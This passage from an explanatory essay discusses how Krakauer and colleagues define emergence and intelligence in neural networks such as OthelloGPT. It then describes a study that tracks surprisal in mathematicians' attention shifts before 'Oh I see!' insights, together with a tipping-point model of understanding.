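- compressed internal representations that the system uses
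- a new set of basic elements for representing regularities
- abilities that carry over to different tasks

A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, but Krakauer's team don't count its sudden success as emergence.

A network trained on modular addition meets these standards fairly well, because five frequencies explain most of its scores. The linear student doesn't, because it is a list of 1,000 weights both before and after training. These judgements don't depend on how fast accuracy rose in either case.

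Krakauer and colleagues also discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside the network. Another study described its internal model as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer's team think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on the representation to predict moves.

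They also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. Physicists, for instance, use the inverse square law for gravity, electricity and sound. This definition of intelligence is close to the web view, but it also requires a few ideas to connect many problems. In 2025, they saw little reason to expect language models to be intelligent in this sense. Their comparison with calculators looks weaker now that AI models have produced groundbreaking mathematics, though we can't tell from the results alone how economical the reasoning was.

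Their best example of sudden understanding is a person learning from a verbal explanation. Monkeys and humans can learn two sets of arbitrary pairings by trial and error, and their brain activity comes to represent which set applies. A person who receives a verbal explanation can form the same representation in minutes because they already understand language, which took years to learn.

Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown this kind of change in a language model. GPT-3 got much better at restoring scrambled words when its prompt included a single example, but the example didn't change the model's parameters, and the improvement would not have lasted beyond that prompt.

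### "Oh I see!" at the blackboard

Sudden insights in people may also follow a hidden build-up. For *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025) filmed mathematicians working alone at blackboards on problems from the Putnam competition, in which the median score is usually zero or one out of 120. Across 14 sessions, they recorded 4,653 shifts of attention between things on the board, such as from an equation to a diagram, and 27 moments when someone said something like "Oh I see!" The main analysis covered six mathematicians, 12 sessions and 24 insights.

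For each shift, the team calculated the surprisal, the same measure of surprise used in a language model's loss but with base-2 logarithms. They estimated the probabilities from the previous 60 seconds.

One mathematician often looked from a line on the board to a nearby list of numbers. That shift had a probability of about 44% and a surprisal of 1.2. About 30 seconds before an insight, she instead looked from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board, a shift with a probability of 11% and a surprisal of about 3.2.

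Surprisal averaged 1.23 shortly before an insight and 1.07 at times that weren't close to one. The probability of a typical shift therefore fell from 48% to 43% before an insight. The rise in surprisal began more than two minutes before the mathematician spoke. When the researchers randomly shuffled the shifts within each session, they rarely got such a large rise (P = 0.03).

To explain the signal, they built a model in which understanding, U, varies continuously from 0 to 1:

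dU/dt = γ × (1 − U)² / (0.1² + (1 − U)²) − U(1 − U)

The first term is the drive towards a new idea, with strength γ, and the second is the pull of the old one. Without noise, U settles at about 0.11 when γ is 0.1, 0.27 when γ is 0.2 and 0.42 when γ is 0.25. Once γ passes about 0.26, the confused state disappears and U climbs to about 0.96. As γ approaches that point, random disturbances move U further and their effects last longer, which makes the simulated mathematician's shifts of attention less predictable.

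In this model, understanding is continuous but still rises suddenly, so a gradual build-up is compatible with a real jump. But the researchers assumed a single scale of understanding with a tipping point, so the model can't show that either exists. They say it isn't a realistic account of how people think. The mathematicians might also have become less predictable because they were stuck and deliberately tried new connections.

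The early-warning signal is an average over 24 insights, so it doesn't show that an observer could predict a particular one. The team also identified insights by what the mathematicians said, whether or not the idea led to a proof. By Wittgenstein's standard, "Oh I see!" is only a signal, and whether the mathematician had understood depends on what came next.
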